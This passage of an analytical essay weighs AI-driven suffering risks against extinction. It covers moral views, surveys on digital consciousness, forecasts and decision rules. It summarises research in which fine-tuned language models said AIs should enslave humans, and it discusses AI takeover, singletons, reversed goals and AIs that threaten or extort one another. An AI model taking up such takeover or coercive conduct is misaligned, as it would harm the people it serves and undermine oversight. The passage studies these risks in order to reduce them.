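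Yudkowsky prefers to keep early AI designs far from any that could cause mass suffering. Developers would build an AI for limited tasks, have it avoid all side effects its operators hadn't approved, and never try to give it a complete account of human values. They would label examples of death and of fates worse than death the same way, as "bad". If this AI's goal were reversed, it might still kill everyone, but the goal would contain no description of a hell for it to pursue. Yudkowsky thinks developers can keep this distance because hells make up a small share of possible outcomes. Keeping the same distance from ordinary extinction is harder, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it.

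Readers of the article raised two difficulties. An AI that treats death and torture as equally bad has no reason to choose the lesser evil when it can't avoid both, and wouldn't help a patient in agony who begged to die. Values are also comparative, so it is hard to learn that people like being free of pain without learning that they dislike pain. Language models make the second difficulty worse, because their training text describes nearly everything people fear. Developers who build on these models can no longer prevent the system from learning what people fear, so they would have to keep that knowledge out of its goal.

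### Whether anyone has to want the suffering

The main reason for optimism is that hardly anyone wants a terrible future. Sotala and Gloor report Ben West's argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". In his view, people keep animals in factory farms because it is the cheapest way to produce meat, and would stop if meat grown from cells became cheaper. Machines similarly reduced the demand for slave labour. West concedes that efficiency could also produce suffering. His argument applies where a painless method is more efficient, and it is uncertain whether this would be true of worker programs. The argument also has little bearing on extortion, because a painless threat would be useless.

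Carl Shulman argues that even a weak preference for kindness would make pleasure outweigh pain in an advanced civilisation, if both take the same energy to produce. Suppose 1 per cent of the civilisation's resources go to producing as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and 0.1 per cent go to doing the same for pain. The result would be ten times as much pleasure as pain. Pain would outweigh pleasure only if it took less than a tenth as much energy to produce. But the argument counts only against *net* suffering. A thousandth of a civilisation's resources would still produce an astronomical amount of pain, and Sotala and Gloor note that people might create optimised suffering specifically for extortion.

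Daniel accepts that few people or AIs would seek suffering for its own sake, but says such malice is only a tiny part of the worry. Mass suffering could happen by accident. The first digital minds might be "voiceless", unable to tell anyone that they were suffering, and an indifferent AI might find it useful to run simulations or workers that suffer. Competition could also lead agents to cause suffering even if they all dislike it. He cites wars and factory farming as evidence. These show that great suffering doesn't require sadism, though the victims were animals or people who could already suffer.

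Daniel gave that talk in 2017, and his former organisation, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, has since changed its emphasis. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026) says that its main concern is the deliberate creation of suffering. The organisation now studies spite, sadism and punitiveness in AIs even outside conflict, because malice may be more common in machines than optimists assume. Its *Research* page summarises experiments in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code. When asked unrelated questions, some of the models then said that AIs should enslave humans, and in some cases half of the answers were misaligned.

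Those models produced malicious text, which is very different from having a stable wish to hurt anyone. But the results weaken the claim that an AI could become cruel only if someone deliberately made it cruel. The Center has also tested whether training in games where one player's gain is another's loss makes models spiteful, but it had not yet published the results, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025).

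### A superintelligence that prevents suffering

Mass suffering could also arise without a superintelligence, through competition that nobody controls. Bostrom imagines an economy of uploaded human minds that work constantly, and notes that anxious minds might be more productive than happy ones. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that he relies on wellbeing and profit happening to coincide. If the two conflict, employers who treat their workers well will lose to competitors who don't.

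A superintelligence could end this competition by becoming a "singleton", Bostrom's word for a single decision-maker at the highest level of world order. If it had humane values, it could forbid the use of workers that suffer, stop torturers and prevent any rival from growing strong enough to make threats. The same power would let a singleton with other values cause suffering that nobody could stop.

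DiGiovanni argues that making an AI do what its creators want is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks. How much it would help depends on how the AI would come to cause suffering.

| Route | Who wants the suffering | Would an AI that served its makers prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Painful workers | Nobody | Only if the makers cared about non-human minds |
| Simulations | Nobody | Only if the makers cared about simulated minds |
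| Threats | A rival, as leverage | Not reliably, since it might be the target |
| Cruelty | Some of the people in charge | No, if it carried out their orders |
| Reversed goal | The AI, by mistake | Yes, but a nearly successful attempt creates the danger |

Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI a simple fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety checks, so that even a failure wouldn't cause mass suffering. The obvious fallback goal is to reduce suffering, but if several superintelligences exist, the others could coerce this one by creating suffering.

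### Whether digital minds can suffer

Most of these routes require computers that can feel, which surveys suggest experts consider a serious possibility. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, who gave a median probability of 90 per cent that computers with subjective experience are possible in principle. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed a larger group with less specialised knowledge of the question. The table gives the median probability that such a system exists by each date.

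| Respondents | At about the time of the survey | Within about ten years | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 experts (early 2025) | 4.5% | 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040 | 65% |
| 582 AI researchers (May 2024) | 1% | 25% by 2034 | 70% |
| 825 US adults (May 2024) | 5% | 30% by 2034 | 60% |

Respondents disagreed more widely than the medians suggest. The AI researchers' *average* probability for 2024 was about 12 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already thought digital minds likely or important. Respondents to a third survey, by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, were more sceptical. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports that 6 per cent of them said some current AI systems are conscious and 39 per cent said some future ones will be. The question had no "don't know" option, so the other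 61 per cent may include many who were unsure.

*AI and Consciousness* lists the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosophers Ned Block and Peter Godfrey-Smith among those who think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all. Much of the dispute is about whether consciousness depends on what a system does or on what it is made of, a question that surveys cannot settle.

Consciousness isn't enough for suffering either. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposal that a conscious system suffers only if it has a model of itself, has states that feel bad, and can't recognise that model as just a model. A forecast of digital consciousness is therefore an upper limit on the chance of digital suffering. When Caviola and Saad asked about the overall welfare of digital minds ten years after the first one appears, 20 per cent of those who answered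 expected it to be negative, and the median answer was slightly positive. Their question was about minds made in the next few decades, mostly by companies, and not about the workforce of an indifferent superintelligence.

Experiments on current models are more directly relevant to the worker route. *The state of AI consciousness research* (2026) describes a study in which Han, Chalmers and Izmailov rewarded and punished language models in a meaningless maze. They found a direction in the models' internal activity that tracked how well things were going. Pushing a model's activity towards the bad end of this direction made the model gloomier and less confident on unrelated tasks, and it compulsively went back over its mathematics. The same direction existed in models that had never had such training. Simple rewards and punishments can evidently engage something that works like wellbeing, as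 the second step of the worker route requires. The third step also requires that the workers feel it, which the study doesn't show, because the models might have absorbed the pattern from human writing about success and failure.

Checklists based on theories of consciousness also give mixed results. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and their colleagues derived 14 indicators from leading theories. They concluded in 2023, and again in 2026, that no current AI was a strong candidate for consciousness, though developers could probably build one that met many of the indicators. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) found that the evidence against consciousness in language models "is not decisive".

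People might not recognise digital suffering if it occurred. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, AI researchers and the public both gave a median 60 per cent chance that anyone could tell whether an AI had subjective experience. The chance may be lower for Daniel's voiceless minds, which could not report their pain, and a worker program deep inside a superintelligence might never interact with a human.

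## Weighing the categories by moral view and probability

Whether extinction is worse than a future in which one mind in a hundred suffers terribly and the rest are happy depends on more than scope and severity. It also depends on whether happiness can make up for suffering, and on whether anything is lost when people who might have lived never exist. Moral theories differ on both questions. People who agree on both may still disagree about which outcome deserves the most effort, because the outcomes also differ in probability.

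### How five moral views rank the outcomes

The comparison works only if everyone ranks the same cases. In the extinction case, all eight billion people die and no sentient life follows. In the value extinction case, an AI fills the galaxy with unconscious machines but leaves people living comfortably on Earth. The three suffering outcomes are Sotala and Gloor's, which differ in how many have unhappy lives: a fraction of a vast population (astronomical suffering), a majority at some point in time (net suffering), or a majority of everyone who ever lives (pan-generational net suffering). For simplicity, we assume that the happy lives are about as good as the unhappy ones are bad.

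Classical utilitarians add up happiness and subtract suffering, giving equal amounts equal weight. For them, extinction loses all the happiness the future would have held, and value extinction loses nearly all of it, because the people left on Earth are so few compared with those who could have lived. A future with astronomical suffering can be much better than extinction if it also has far more happiness, such as 99 happy people for every miserable one. Sotala and Gloor think classical utilitarians might accept even a net suffering outcome if greater happiness later required it, but would always avoid a pan-generational one.

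Prioritarians hold that helping someone matters more the worse off that person is. In a simplified version, one miserable life cancels out *k* happy ones, and *k* is higher for stricter prioritarians. A population is then better than nothing only if the miserable make up less than 1/(*k* + 1) of it, which is a quarter when *k* is 3 and one in a thousand when *k* is 999. A prioritarian would therefore rank a future in which 1 per cent of people suffer hellishly above extinction only if *k* is less than 99.

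On a third view, which the philosopher Jan Narveson put forward in 1973, morality is about making people happy and is neutral about creating happy people. Most people who hold this view add that creating a miserable person is bad. Extinction is then terrible for the eight billion people who die, but those who are never born lose nothing. Value extinction is much better than extinction because the people on Earth live well. All three suffering outcomes are worse than extinction if enough people suffer, because the happy lives also created don't offset the suffering.

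Neutrality is hard to state consistently. In a standard example, Ann could have a good life, have a very good life, or never exist. If creating her is neutral in both cases, each life is exactly as valuable as her not existing, so the two lives are equally valuable. But the very good life is better for her. Some philosophers avoid the problem by holding that a new life is neutral only if it contains no suffering or frustrated desire, and is otherwise bad. Neutrality also seems to make extinction desirable, because some future lives will certainly be miserable and the happy ones can't compensate for them. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) note in *Population ethical intuitions* that some philosophers draw this conclusion and others dispute it.

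A fourth group of views holds that no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. *Compassionate Principlism*, an article on medical ethics, quotes Derek Parfit's claim that pleasure can't morally outweigh pain, especially when one person feels the pain and another the pleasure. On such views, all three suffering outcomes are worse than extinction and are ranked by how much extreme suffering they contain. In the earlier example of a mostly miserable civilisation, the far larger and mostly happy population that follows makes the total positive but also adds more victims of extreme suffering. This can reverse the classical ranking, because someone who thinks torture can't be outweighed would prefer that history had ended before the later centuries that a classical utilitarian would welcome.

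A drawback of this view is that it implies one person's torture makes an otherwise perfect galaxy worse than an empty one. Its defenders can fall back on a claim about actions, that nobody may cause the torture for the sake of other people's happiness, regardless of which galaxy is better.

That retreat leads towards rights-based theories, in which right and wrong depend on how people treat one another, not on a total. Killing eight billion people violates their right to life, but failing to create their descendants violates nobody's rights. In the value extinction, people keep their lives but lose their say over the future. In the suffering outcomes, each victim has a claim against whoever causes or permits the suffering, and Sotala and Gloor add that a mind in agony with no way out has lost its autonomy. Happy bystanders don't cancel these claims, even if they outnumber the victims. Under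 a theory that gives rights only to humans, however, the suffering of digital minds might not count as wrong.

Sotala and Gloor don't rank value extinction under each view, so that column of the table follows from the definitions and the case described above.

| Moral view | Extinction | Value extinction with survivors | Astronomical suffering | Net suffering | Pan-generational net suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
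| Classical utilitarianism | Loses all future happiness | Almost as bad as extinction | Better than extinction if most are happy | Worse while it lasts, but later happiness can justify it | Worse than extinction |
| Priority to the worst off | Loses all future happiness | Almost as bad as extinction | Depends on the weight given to victims | Worse while it lasts, and harder to justify | Worse than extinction |
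| Neutrality about creating happy people | Bad for those who die | Much better than extinction | Worse than extinction | Worse than extinction | Worse than extinction |
| Extreme suffering can't be outweighed | Better than any suffering outcome | Better than any suffering outcome | Worse than extinction | Worse than extinction | Worse than extinction |
| Rights-based | Violates everyone's right to life | Violates autonomy, spares lives | Violates each victim's rights | Same, with more victims | Same, with more victims |

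The rights-based row has no overall order because rights-based theories differ on whether violations add up. If they do, torturing 10^18 people is worse than killing eight billion. Otherwise, both outcomes are forbidden and neither ranks as worse.

### How much happiness people require

Sotala and Gloor chose views that give people reason to worry about suffering and left out intuitions that point the other way, so their survey doesn't show how many people hold each view. Caviola and colleagues tested some of the intuitions by asking Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, and the rest extremely unhappy, with feelings like torture. Participants gave the percentage of people who would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence. Later versions used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable)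 to +100 (the greatest bliss imaginable), and one specified that the good and bad experiences were equally intense.

| Happiness and suffering compared | Average share of happy people required | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|
| Falling in love and torture | 75.6% | 3.1 |
| Extreme happiness and extreme suffering | 72.0% | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness and extreme suffering | 82.0% | 4.5 |
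| Extreme happiness and mild suffering | 61.9% | 1.6 |
| Mild happiness and mild suffering | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| Mild and explicitly equal in intensity | 61.8% | 1.6 |

The averages for happiness and suffering that were both extreme or both mild lie between classical utilitarianism, which requires just over half if the two are equally intense, and the view that no amount of happiness makes up for suffering. The first result may partly reflect a belief that torture is more intense than love, but the last can't, because participants had accepted that the experiences were equally intense. In that last result, the most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of participants answered 50 or 51. Many people apparently weigh happiness and suffering equally, while others require much more happiness.

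Participants' answers varied little with intensity, which makes them a weak guide to extreme cases. The researchers' scale puts very mild happiness at +1 and the worst suffering at −100. At those intensities, a classical utilitarian would need 99 per cent of people to be happy for the happiness to balance the suffering, but participants asked for 82 per cent. With the intensities reversed, about 1 per cent would be enough, but participants asked for 62 per cent.

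The wording of the question also affects people's answers. David Althaus, a co-author of the study, has described a pilot that asked how many times more happy people than unhappy people the world would need. The median answer was 8.5, compared with 3 or 4 when a mathematically equivalent question asked for percentages.

People also answer differently when they have to cause the suffering. In a pilot with only 14 participants, cited by Caviola and colleagues, Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman offered a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and others ten times as much pleasure. Everyone refused to press it. The lowest acceptable amount of pleasure was 800 minutes if it all went to a single person. If it was instead spread across many people for a minute each, all but one participant said no number of people would be enough.

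The experiments give little support to neutrality about new lives. In a study of 157 people, Caviola and colleagues asked whether one extra person would improve a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), where 4 meant no change, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy person scored 3.08, so participants gave happiness and unhappiness about equal weight. But in another pilot that Althaus described, a magical machine created the new person at the push of a button. Creating a happy person then scored 4.4, barely above neutral, and creating an unhappy one scored 1.4. The public could therefore appear to support or oppose neutrality depending on which study is cited.

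Althaus's *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* separates the moral and factual parts of the question. The N-ratio is the amount of good needed to outweigh one unit of bad, and the E-ratio is the amount of bad one expects for each unit of good. A future is good on balance if the product of the two ratios is less than 1. For example, if people expect one unit of suffering for every five of happiness, the E-ratio is 0.2. That future is good on balance with an N-ratio of 3, which gives a product of 0.6, but bad on balance with the pilot's N-ratio of 8.5, which gives 1.7.

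*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry from Caviola and colleagues' experiments to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report and finds that the world's total becomes negative. This goes further than the experiments support, because participants were weighing torture or an equally artificial alternative, whereas a low score in the report means someone is dissatisfied with life. Sotala and Gloor caution that satisfaction and negative feelings are separate. They cite research in the slums of Calcutta, where people were less satisfied than the better-off but more satisfied than outsiders might expect.

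### From the worst risk to the first priority

Suppose someone has settled on a moral view and concluded that a hellish future would be the worst outcome of all. Daniel sets out a tempting argument for what to do next, though he doesn't accuse anyone of having made it:

1. The best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks.
2. S-risks are the worst risks.
3. So the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks.

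The argument fails because "worst" changes meaning between steps. In the second step, it refers only to scope and severity. The first step is true only if "worst" also covers the risk's probability, tractability (how much anyone can do about it) and neglectedness (how few people are already working on it). If s-risks had a probability of zero, or nobody could reduce them, working on them would achieve nothing.

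The same mistake can lead people to prioritise preventing extinction over preventing lesser disasters. An outcome in the pan-generational row affects more people than one in the global row, but a government might still do more good by preventing a likely pandemic than by trying to prevent an extinction it can't influence.

Priorities should also depend on how much work can reduce each risk, not just on its probability multiplied by its severity. Suppose two risks each carry an expected loss of 5 points, and a year of work would remove a hundredth of the first or a tenth of the second. That year would gain 0.05 points if spent on the first risk and 0.5 points if spent on the second. Daniel thinks the neglect of s-risks may have left easy gains of this kind, and in 2017 he knew of only one organisation in effective altruism that focused on them explicitly. But a problem can also be neglected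 because nobody knows how to solve it.

### What forecasters have estimated

Axios observes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill everyone, and the available forecasts are informed guesses. The forecasts also cover different outcomes. The newest one in the table comes from a conference of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, giving different questions to different respondents. The last four rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, where superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) debated with specialists.

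| Respondents | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI's long-run effect is "extremely bad", such as human extinction | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | People can't control AI, which causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 10% |
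| AI specialists, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years, before 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Same | 2.13% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Same | 0.38% |

The summit's 25 per cent is the highest figure, but the question combined extinction with disempowerment and wasn't limited to AI. People who attend such a summit have also usually chosen their careers because they think the danger is great. The mean answer was 34 per cent, so some respondents gave very high numbers.

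In the tournament, the specialists thought a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity was four times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters thought it was between five and six times as likely. Reports often don't distinguish between the two groups. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI this century as near 3 per cent, which was the specialists' figure and about eight times the superforecasters'.

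IDM also reports that many risk-governance frameworks call a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". The specialists' 12 per cent covers 78 years. If the risk were spread evenly, that would be about 0.8 per cent in each five-year period. AI risk probably isn't spread evenly, so a forecast has to cover the same five years to be comparable with such a threshold.

Some forecasts concern lesser harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 25 per cent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. This outcome's place on the grid depends on whether citizens could later restore democracy.

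None of the questions in the table covers mass suffering separately. A question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a 2023 study of eleven people sceptical about AI risk and eleven concerned about it, came closer. It included very low self-reported well-being as a bad outcome, but grouped it with extinction and declines in population. Self-reports would also miss digital minds that could not report anything.

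The main probability estimates for suffering outcomes are verbal comparisons with extinction. Sotala and Gloor call s-risks comparable to extinction in probability, and Daniel says they are "not much more unlikely" than extinction from AI. DiGiovanni writes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction.

Sotala and Gloor base their case partly on the routes to suffering already described and partly on a general argument about competition. They argue that if evolution and rivalry push a civilisation in directions nobody chose, the changes are more likely to be bad than good, because many things must go right for life to go well and a single failure can ruin it. They call this the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's line that each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. They add that bad experiences affect people more strongly and for longer than good ones. The argument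 gives a reason to expect some suffering in an uncontrolled future, but it doesn't help much in judging how probable suffering is compared with extinction, since such a future could equally end with nobody left.

Daniel argues that s-risks need no technology beyond what people who fear extinction by AI already expect, namely superintelligence and perhaps conscious machines. He also warns that people underrate unprecedented events because they can't recall an example. Both points are fair, but extinction by AI is also unprecedented, so correcting for that bias would raise our estimates of both. Mass suffering also usually requires more steps than extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that a misaligned AI has a 20 per cent chance of taking over, digital minds have a 50 per cent chance of being able to suffer, and such an AI has a 10 per cent chance of creating vast numbers of them in misery.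 The chance of mass suffering is then 1 per cent, a fifth of the 5 per cent chance of extinction that Greenblatt's figures imply if the chance of takeover is the same.

DiGiovanni gives two reasons why s-risks might be very improbable: nobody has direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future towards goals other than suffering. However, DiGiovanni's comparison covers only the worst s-risks, while Sotala and Gloor include any future with vastly more suffering than Earth has seen so far. The two claims could both be true if, for example, there were a 5 per cent chance that a small minority of a huge civilisation suffers and a 0.1 per cent chance that everyone suffers extremely.

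A less likely outcome can matter more if it is much worse. A 5% chance of losing 10 points of value is an expected loss of 0.5 points, while a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000 is an expected loss of 5. DiGiovanni's case for concentrating on the worst outcomes depends on a few improbable futures containing most of the expected suffering.

### A break-even calculation

An invented example shows how severity and probability trade off. Let a good future be worth 100, extinction 0 and a suffering outcome −*W*. Extinction loses 100 points compared with the good future, and the suffering outcome loses 100 + *W*. If extinction has a 5 per cent chance and the suffering outcome a 0.1 per cent chance, their expected losses are equal when

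0.05 × 100 = 0.001 × (100 + *W*)

which gives *W* = 4,900. Someone who thinks the suffering outcome is worse than −4,900 should expect to lose more from it than from extinction, even though extinction is fifty times as likely.

The general formula is *W* = 100 × (*p* ÷ *q* − 1), where *p* is the probability of extinction and *q* that of the suffering outcome. *W* depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so multiplying both by ten leaves it unchanged.

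| Chance of extinction | Suffering outcome at 0.01% | At 0.1% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | 900 | 0 |
| 5% | 49,900 | 4,900 | 400 |
| 25% | 249,900 | 24,900 | 2,400 |

If Sotala and Gloor are right that the probabilities are comparable, *W* is close to zero, and any outcome clearly worse than extinction has the greater expected loss. *W* may have to be in the thousands or more if DiGiovanni is right about the worst outcomes. Published estimates of the probability of extinction range from 0.38 to 25 per cent, a factor of about 66, without adjusting for differences in the questions asked. The probability of the suffering outcome could easily be uncertain by a larger factor, because there are no surveys or past cases to narrow it.

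*W* combines a moral judgement with a factual one. It equals 100 × *k* × *m*, where *k* is the weight given to suffering relative to happiness, and *m* is the amount of suffering in the bad future divided by the amount of happiness in the good one. For *W* to reach 4,900, *k* × *m* must be 49. For a classical utilitarian, *k* is 1, so the bad future would have to contain 49 times as much suffering as the good future contained happiness. With the 3-to-1 weighting from the experiments, it would need about 16 times as much. For a strict prioritarian with a *k* of 999, a twentieth as much would be enough.

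If the two futures are the same size, a classical utilitarian would consider a 2.5 per cent chance of the suffering outcome as bad as a 5 per cent chance of extinction. At the 3-to-1 weighting, the equivalent chance is 1.25 per cent. On the view Forethought describes, where the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, it is about 0.0005 per cent.

The break-even point also depends on the value of the future that would be lost. If extinction would destroy a mediocre future worth 10 points, as in MacAskill's example, the break-even *W* falls from 4,900 to 490. If the suffering outcome would replace extinction rather than a good future, the loss is just *W*.

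The calculation breaks down for someone who thinks that nothing can outweigh extreme suffering. *W* is then infinite, and even a tiny chance of a hell outweighs near-certain extinction. Daniel denies that concern about s-risks is Pascal's wager, the argument that people should obey religious commands because hell would be so terrible, however unlikely. He says the concern rests on scientific theories and evidence instead of one arbitrarily chosen set of ancient books. That is a reason to treat the probability as more than a guess, but if *W* is infinite, even a baseless guess would settle the comparison. To avoid this, someone who gives extreme suffering infinite weight needs either to make the weight finite or to adopt a rule for ignoring very small probabilities.

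### Maxipok and maximin

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, "maxipok", that avoids such calculations. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He rejected another rule, "maximin", under which people should choose the action with the best worst-case outcome. Extinction is possible whatever anyone does, he argued, so every action has the same worst case. People following maximin would then choose whatever was best on the assumption that extinction was coming, such as enjoying the time they had left.

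Sotala and Gloor reply that extinction is not the worst case. If some futures are worse, following maximin means avoiding those, which might not differ much from following maxipok. They accept maxipok as written, since permanent hells can count as existential catastrophes, but object that in practice people read it as a rule against extinction.

Their reply corrects Bostrom's premise but doesn't make maximin defensible. If every available action leaves some chance of a hell, the worst cases are equal again, and maximin again implies that we should party as if there were no tomorrow. If an action could remove that chance entirely, maximin would recommend it almost regardless of its other consequences. Suppose policy A carries a 50 per cent chance of extinction and no chance of a hell, while policy B carries a one-in-a-million chance of a hell and otherwise leads to a good future. Maximin selects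 policy A, whereas maxipok selects policy B, as nearly everyone would.

Maxipok has the opposite weakness, because it treats all existential catastrophes alike. Under this rule, a 4.9 per cent chance of a permanent hell worth −4,900 is better than a 5 per cent chance of extinction, because it leaves a 95.1 per cent chance of an OK outcome instead of 95 per cent. But the expected value is −145 with the risk of hell and 95 with the risk of extinction.

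It also ignores differences between OK outcomes. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) imagines that governments could form a strong world government to stop terrorists from making bioweapons. This would cut the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but its permanent authoritarian controls would make the future 5 per cent less valuable. If the future is otherwise worth 100, the paper divides the effect of the decision in two:

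- Existential impact: (1.00 − 0.99) × 100 = +1
- Trajectory impact: 1.00 × (95 − 100) = −5

The total is −4, yet maxipok recommends the world government because it considers only the first line.

Maxipok would be a safe rule if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best, and nobody's actions could produce anything in between. *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) calls this assumption "Dichotomy". Bostrom's reason for believing it was that sufficiently good civilisations might gradually converge on the best path. The paper's main counterexample is an immortal dictator who might never learn what is good, or might not care, and who could shape society in almost any way. Suffering outcomes are a further problem for Dichotomy because they are far worse than worthless, so they fall into neither group. The paper concludes that people should also try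 to improve early decisions that could become permanent, such as the values of powerful AIs and the design of the first global institutions.

Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, and it is still sensible to follow when a measure prevents extinction without affecting anything else. Decisions are harder when the measure has other effects.

### Measures that lower one risk without raising the other

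People with different moral views can disagree about a measure that makes extinction less likely but mass suffering more likely, or the reverse. Sotala and Gloor suggest that people with different values look for measures that reduce one or both risks without increasing either, instead of fighting over measures that trade one risk for the other. Everyone would have a reason to support measures of the first kind.

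In DiGiovanni's example, one group lobbies governments against space exploration because it could spread suffering, while another lobbies for it because it could spread flourishing. If their efforts cancel out, both groups have wasted their money, and both would have done better to agree on rules for how people treat the minds they create in space.

DiGiovanni also argues that people who are unsure which moral view is right have a reason to prevent severe suffering, because it is bad according to most moral views, even though those views differ on what is good. The rival argument is that preventing extinction keeps humanity's options open, including the chance to discover a better moral view. DiGiovanni replies that an AI that had taken control would remove those options whether it killed people or made them suffer. This reply applies to AI takeover but not to a pandemic, where preventing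 extinction would leave people in charge of their future.

Finding measures that affect only one risk is harder than it sounds. Daniel gives the example of disaster shelters, which make extinction less likely but, to a first approximation, don't change how the future goes if people survive. Suppose 1 per cent of futures in which people survive are hells. Cutting the risk of extinction from 5 per cent to zero then raises the overall chance of a hell from 0.95 to 1 per cent, because people are more likely to survive. If a good future is worth 100 points, extinction 0 and a hell −4,900, the average future in which people survive is worth 50 points (99 − 49). The shelters therefore do good unless a hell is worse than −9,900.

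Someone who accepts a larger figure might conclude that extinction is preferable. But that conclusion depends on guesses about both the 1 per cent and *W*, and acting on it would mean helping to kill people who want to live. DiGiovanni warns that people who try to minimise suffering can do great damage if they misjudge the consequences, and advises promoting concern about suffering only along with that caution.

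Daniel's example of the opposite kind is an AI that shuts itself down after 1,000 years. It would limit how long extreme suffering could last, but would do little against extinction, which could happen long before then. According to DiGiovanni, persuading people to care about more kinds of minds might make future civilisations less cruel to them, but might also lead those civilisations to create many more such minds, some of them miserable.

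AI alignment work more clearly helps prevent extinction than suffering. Sotala and Gloor recommend it for both, since most people don't want a future full of suffering. DiGiovanni thinks it is unlikely to reliably help prevent s-risks, because it would also give cruel people control over a powerful tool and make near misses possible. Better security at AI companies would make it harder for such people to seize a model.

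Cooperation between developers looks more promising for both risks. Companies in a race have a reason to skip safety measures that guard against rare disasters but don't improve their products. If they slowed down together, they could test for failures that might kill everyone. They could also agree on how their AIs should bargain, so that separately trained systems would be less likely to threaten each other.
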